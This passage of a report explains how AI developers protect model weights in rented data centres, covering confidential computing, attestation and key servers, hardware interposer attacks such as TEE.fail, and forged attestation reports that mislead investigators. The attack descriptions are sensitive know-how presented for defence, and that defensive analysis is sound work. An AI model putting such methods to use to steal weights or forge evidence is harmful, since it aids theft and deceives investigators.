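Google DeepMind has used the same scale in its safety framework, recommending higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. It works mostly in data centres owned by its parent company, so the people who run its hosts are colleagues, and an investigation would stay within one corporate group. OpenAI, like Anthropic, rents much of its computing. In 2024 OpenAI publicly called for GPUs that decrypt weights only after their identity is verified, and for stricter physical security in data centres, such as two-person rules and bans on carrying storage devices in or out. Those measures are aimed at people who work in the data centres.

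RAND's suggestions for SL5, the top security level, included completely isolated networks, physical limits on how much data can leave them, and special hardware that holds the weights and only answers requests. Later proposals include data centre designs meant to meet SL5. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and by April 2026 it had launched several "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

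Strict limits on outgoing data can be practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A link limited to 10 megabits a second can carry about 200 six-kilobyte answers a second. Sending two terabytes of weights over the same link would take about 18.5 days, even if nothing else used it.

A provider would have to work very differently in such a building:

- **Access.** Staff couldn't manage the servers from a remote office. A small number of vetted people would work on site in pairs, and they would destroy broken disks there instead of returning them to the manufacturer.
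- **Logging.** With only a few outgoing links, the provider could account for all the data that leaves. The tenant would need its own continuous copy of these records, along with the door and maintenance logs, so that an executive couldn't quietly edit the only version.
- **Inspection.** The tenant would have to check the servers and cabling when they arrive and again after repairs. Amazon's standard terms rule this out.

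These measures would help with all three problems in the dispute, since they would make it harder for a thief to copy the weights, get them out or hide the traces. They would also be very expensive to repeat in every region where customers use Claude. A developer could more easily start with one or two such sites for training and for unreleased models, but the weights of its public models would stay in ordinary data centres for longer.

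## Confidential computing as a substitute for inspection

A developer can try to keep the provider's staff from reading its weights even in an ordinary data centre. Confidential computing encrypts a running machine's memory so that the host's operator can't read it. Remote attestation gives the developer a statement, signed by the chip, about the hardware and software in use. The developer can withhold the key to its weights until it has checked that statement, without sending anyone to the data centre.

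### From encrypted files to a running model

Anthropic worked out a design of this kind with Pattern Labs, an AI security company. Somewhat simplified, the process in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) runs as follows:

1. The tenant encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage. It keeps the decryption key on a key server, which hands out the key only under conditions that the tenant sets.
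2. The provider starts a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The hypervisor never has the memory key, so a memory image taken from the host is unreadable.
3. While the machine starts, the hardware measures its software. It computes a hash of each part before that part runs and combines it with the result so far: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next part). Changing a single byte anywhere gives a different final value.
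4. The chip puts the final value into a report, together with a public key that the virtual machine has just created, and signs the report.
5. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the value matches software the tenant has approved.
6. If both checks succeed, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the machine that created the public key can decrypt the message.
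7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs.

If a technician edits the software to also save the decrypted weights to a disk, the software's measurement changes and the key server does not release the decryption key. The technician is left with a terabyte of encrypted data, which may still be worth stealing because a thief can keep it in case the key leaks later.

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code of the software that handles the weights, build it independently, and confirm that the result is identical to the program in use. This is practical because the software contains neither the weights nor the key, so it doesn't need to be secret.

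### What Nvidia's GPUs protect

Nvidia's confidential mode needs a CPU that can encrypt virtual machines, because the GPU can't protect the rest of the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV as the options, and recommends the SEV-SNP version for AMD.

The GPU signs its own report. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company builds a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture, and no software can read the key. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the tenant's checking program reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and requests the matching reference files from Nvidia. Nvidia also offers a service that checks the GPU's and the processor's evidence together.

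| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected area |
| Data between GPUs | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs | Protected across a rack of 72 GPUs |
| GPU memory | Closed to outsiders but not encrypted | Closed to outsiders; sources disagree about encryption | Protected, according to Nvidia |
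| Signed report | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia left out encryption between the GPUs in eight-GPU Hopper servers to make the servers faster. That gap matters for large models because the GPUs running them constantly exchange data.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory, which matters to a tenant that fears physical theft. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption as one of Blackwell's improvements over the H100. *CloakLM*, a year later, says the weights sit unencrypted in memory on both generations, protected only by access rules, because encrypting every access would slow the GPU too much. *CloakLM* is probably right. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but it found almost no slowdown in the GPU's own calculations, and all the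 slowdown it traces comes from moving data to and between GPUs. Even if the memory is unencrypted, tapping it would be much harder than tapping an ordinary memory module in a slot, because it is in the same package as the GPU chip.

Speed is no longer a good reason to avoid confidential computing for serving models. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, compared speeds with it on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. A large model ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Badly configured software ran 30% to 40% slower, and training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal speed, although its own tests on the B300 found losses between 1% and 7.5%.

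These tests measured only speed. Gu and colleagues complained in 2025 that Nvidia disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether the protection would withstand attacks. The tenant also relies on Nvidia for the GPU, its signing key and the reference values for checking the report.

### What was missing in Anthropic's own version

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how the company was adapting the design for Claude. Most of the software that serves the model changes often, so Anthropic leaves it outside the protected part. A small loader in a separate virtual machine is the only program that handles decrypted weights. It accepts requests from the rest of the software but runs only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed after several engineers reviewed them. An intruder who took over the ordinary serving software therefore couldn't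 read the weights.

Anthropic wanted three features from the hardware. It could already get a signed measurement and disabled debugging, but the third, encrypted memory that a host could share with its AI chips, depended on features that weren't yet well established. Until they were, Anthropic planned to rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. This interim version would stop a thief who came in through Anthropic's own systems, but perhaps not a provider's engineer who controlled the hypervisor.

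Nvidia's recent GPUs supply much of what was missing. But Anthropic also runs Claude on AI chips designed by Google and Amazon, and it noted in 2025 that not all such chips fully supported confidential computing. It said the work was at an early stage and did not announce a date for using confidential computing.

The location of the key server also affects how much a tenant has to trust its provider:

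| Where the key server runs | Who could misuse it | Who has the log of released keys |
|---|---|---|
| In the provider's key service | The provider's staff, or anyone who takes over the tenant's administrator account | Provider writes it, tenant can read it |
| On the tenant's own machine elsewhere | The tenant's staff, or someone who breaks into that machine | Tenant |
| Inside the confidential machine | Only someone who breaks the hardware or the software inside it | Nobody, unless the machine sends its log elsewhere |

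Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the provider's key service the most convenient place to keep the key that decrypts the weights. They warn that a thief with the tenant's administrator account could edit the conditions for releasing the key and then decrypt the weights without a confidential machine. The tenant's control-plane log should at least record such an edit. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require a key server inside the confidential machine. A key server on the tenant's own premises would help an investigation because no provider can alter or delete its log.

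### The record an investigator gets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key server so that its owner can trace misuse. Each entry can include the time, the chip's identity and firmware versions, the software measurement, and whether the server released the key. The tenant decides how long to keep these entries, which is better than having to ask a provider for host logs that may have already expired.

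Suppose a copy of a model appears for sale, and the log lists 600 machines that received the model's decryption key. If 590 of them ran current firmware and 10 ran a version with a known flaw, investigators would start with the 10. Without encryption, they would also have to consider every storage server and disk that had ever held the files.

Alerts on refused key requests could also reveal an attempted theft before it succeeds. A request from a chip the tenant doesn't rent, or from a known chip with an unfamiliar measurement, may mean that someone is trying to start the model in an unauthorized environment.

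The record is weaker evidence of what happened after the key was released. Nvidia notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the loader three hours later, the log still contains only a healthy start. Requesting a new report every hour might not help, because the measurement covers the software loaded at startup and may not change when someone injects a program into memory.

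Approved software can also become unsafe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. The tenant has to remove such versions from the approved list promptly, or the log will record the theft only as a normal start of approved software.

### Evidence that nobody can collect

Encrypted memory also blocks honest investigators. The provider can no longer examine a running guest by virtual machine introspection, because it would get only encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list disabled breakpoints, traces and counters among the basic properties of a confidential machine. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia had deliberately switched off detailed profiling and precise timers on Blackwell GPUs, since these could leak protected data. They could still trace programs' calls to the GPU driver. An investigator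 might learn from such a trace which program used the GPU, but not what it did with the weights.

The tenant can't read the memory from the host either. If its virtual machine accepts logins, the tenant can still run a memory tool inside it. But no other layer can read the memory, so the tenant can't follow Dykstra and Sherman's advice to compare the result with evidence from another layer. If the virtual machine doesn't accept logins, as in the safest designs, the tenant has only the logs that the software's developers chose to send out.

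Adding a forensic tool after an incident changes the machine's measurement, so the tenant has to approve the new version and restart the machine, which erases the memory it wanted to examine. Restarting in debugging mode isn't safe with the real weights because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, anyone who can decrypt them in that mode can probably also decrypt them outside the protected machine. An investigator could use dummy weights to study how the intruder got in, but not to find out what the intruder took.

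Whether the protection of confidential computing is worth the lost evidence depends on the suspect. It is worth far more than the evidence against a curious technician or a neighbouring tenant, who could otherwise have read the memory without leaving a trace that the tenant could find. But an outsider who got in through a flaw in the tenant's own software is harder to detect, because the provider can't observe the guest. The provider still has door records, restart times and traffic volumes in both cases.

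### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that bypass memory encryption with cheap hardware. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company van Schaik |
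| Products | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |
| Cost | Under €50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | The server's motherboard | The server's memory | The server's memory, plus control of the host's operating system |
| Result | Reading and changing protected memory | Reading secrets, including signing keys | Stolen signing keys and forged reports |

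SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program, not a whole virtual machine. The costs of the two DDR4 attacks come from KU Leuven and from Keysight (2025), which puts the hardware at $50 to $1,000. TEE.fail is the most relevant attack for AI companies because recent servers use DDR5. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes it as taking three minutes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, which would have limited its use to well-funded attackers.

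The attacks all work because server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so someone who can observe the encrypted traffic can recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues attribute this method of encryption to the growth in protected memory, from 512 megabytes on earlier chips to a terabyte. Intel told them that it couldn't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

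Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check while running GPU work without any protection, and they did so without breaking the encryption on Nvidia's GPUs. They stole the signing key of an Intel processor and used it to forge the processor's half of the evidence. For the GPU's half, they presented a genuine report from a different computer as their own.

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop people with physical access. Intel cited its 2021 publication and declined to list the first two attacks as a vulnerability. It recommended an optional integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for DDR5 and names three affected server generations, the latest being Xeon 6. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue fixes for TEE.fail.

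The reply is consistent with what the two companies had published. But many tenants want confidential computing because they don't want to rely on the provider, whose staff have physical access to the hardware. RAND's report, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, requires protection against physical attacks for models at its two highest security levels. Current server processors don't meet that requirement unless they are kept in a well-guarded building.

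Confidential computing still makes theft much harder for most insiders, because an engineer at a desk can no longer read a customer's memory. A technician has to open a server and, for TEE.fail, also control its operating system, which the tenant runs on bare metal. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without leaving any trace. The best evidence of such a theft would probably be the provider's door records, camera footage and repair orders, or the interposer itself if someone inspected the server and found it there before the thief removed it.

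### Forged reports as false evidence

A thief with a stolen signing key can set up an unprotected computer, send the key server a forged report, and receive the key that decrypts the weights. The tenant's log would then falsely record that this key went to a genuine, fully updated processor in the approved state.

After a leak, this entry would mislead investigators into ruling out the machine because its record was perfect, and spending their time on the ones with old firmware. The provider could also cite the log as proof that its servers were in order. The tenant could answer that the entry might be forged, but could not show this from the log alone.

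The thief may not need access to the provider's building. If a key server accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, the thief could buy a server, extract its signing key at home and forge a report. The thief would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key server, which a stolen password might provide.

Chuang and colleagues recommend that key servers accept only processors listed as being in secure locations, or at least require proof that the machine is in a real cloud data centre. Several blockchain services that had let anyone with a genuine chip join were introducing such checks. Intel similarly suggests that the owner of a group of servers identify the certificates of the chips it controls.

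A list of approved chips would also help investigators find forgeries, because a forged report should carry the identity of the chip whose key the thief stole. If the log contains a release to a processor that was in a repair room that day, or to one that seems to have been running in two places at once, the entry is probably false. The signed report can replace an inspection of the software, but the tenant still needs the provider's inventory and repair records to know where the chip was.

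### A software attack in 2026

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged attestation reports without physical access to the hardware. The attack works on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. It requires full control of the host and its firmware, which the provider has. They note that an attacker could replace the firmware through the management controller, so an engineer could carry out the attack from an office without leaving a record of entering the data center.

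AMD had designed these chips so that a break-in through old firmware wouldn't endanger newer versions. Each chip contains a secret number, the root seed. To make the signing key for a given firmware version, the chip hashes the seed repeatedly, fewer times for newer versions. In simplified form:

- for version 20, the chip hashes the seed 255 − 20 = 235 times;
- for version 10, it hashes the seed 255 − 10 = 245 times.

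Anyone with the value for version 20 can hash it ten more times to get the value for version 10, but hashes can't be reversed to get from version 10 to version 20. So an attacker who breaks into a machine with version 10 shouldn't be able to sign reports for version 20.

Shen and Qin obtained the root seed, from which they could compute the key for every version. A compromised Milan server can therefore claim to have the latest firmware, and the tenant's check will succeed. They reported the first stage of the attack to AMD in January and the second in April. AMD has published a security notice about the first stage.

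A tenant can protect itself by refusing reports from Milan processors, since Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on that generation. Past records are harder to fix, because the attack starts from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, and someone may have worked out the rest before Shen and Qin did. A tenant that relied on Milan servers can no longer treat its old log entries as strong evidence that the hosts were sound.

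KU Leuven's team published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software updates. In TU Graz's May 2026 talk *Past the Perimeter*, the speaker explained that Battering RAM defeats those updates too. Anyone writing a contract that relies on attestation should probably expect more such results and specify the chips and firmware versions whose attestations count as proof.

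### Private Cloud Compute

Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders check a cloud service without visiting it. Its Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Under the design it announced in 2024, Apple publishes the software that runs on these servers and lists each version's measurement in a public log that it can't edit without detection. A user's device checks the server's signed report against this log and encrypts the request only for servers that run a listed version. Security researchers can download the same software and search it for flaws that could leak data.

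In June 2026 Apple extended the service beyond its own data centres to Google Cloud, which made Apple a tenant. The service runs there on Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip, according to CIO Dive (2026). Apple says its core privacy and security requirements haven't changed. Google Cloud (2026) says the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency.

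An AI developer could do much the same by publishing its loader and a log of approved versions. Its customers and outside researchers could then check that the software doesn't copy weights or prompts. This avoids the providers' main objections to inspections, because any number of people can download a program without entering a building or seeing another customer's data. A researcher who finds a flaw also helps everyone who relies on the software.

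However, inspecting the published software doesn't reveal an interposer in a memory slot. TEE.fail broke Intel's TDX, among other technologies, so Apple, like other tenants, has to trust Google to guard the servers. If the design requires valid evidence from both the Intel processor and the Titan chip, an attacker would have to forge both, which should be considerably harder.

Apple's design is also a poor model for investigating an incident. To protect users, Apple's 2024 requirements rule out remote logins by administrators, allow only preselected logs to leave a server, and have the server delete each request after answering it. A developer that copied all of this might be very confident that no ordinary theft could occur, but have almost nothing to examine if one did. A developer protecting weights rather than private messages can keep a detailed log of who loaded the weights without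 recording anything about its users.

### Use for leading models in late 2026

There seems to be no public figure for how much of the leading models' workload runs on confidential GPUs. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s in confidential mode as a regular service, and that no cloud offered a confidential version of Nvidia's B100.

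Several companies have adopted the technology since then or announced plans to:

- Apple uses it on Google Cloud for models that it built with Google, based on the technology behind Gemini.
- Google planned to offer Gemini on Blackwell GPUs in customers' own buildings, with protection for both the customers' prompts and Google's model, according to Nvidia.
- Dell and SpaceXAI use it to protect model weights on customers' premises.
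- Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service in which neither the infrastructure provider nor Cohere, which develops AI models, should be able to read users' prompts.

Most of these arrangements protect prompts from the companies that handle them, or weights from the customers who host them. A developer who wants to keep weights from a large cloud provider has a somewhat different problem, for which Nvidia now offers a product called Confidential Bare Metal. According to Nvidia, AI labs run and check the machines themselves, without having to trust the infrastructure provider. Because the labs control the host's operating system, they might also be able to collect more evidence after an incident than they could from a rented confidential virtual machine.

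OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have announced that they serve their main models this way. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts, with about 70% confidence, that both will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Such services would encrypt the weights on the machines that answer users' requests. But protecting training slows it down more than protecting inference does, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic left training out of their design, so unencrypted copies of the weights could remain on the training machines.
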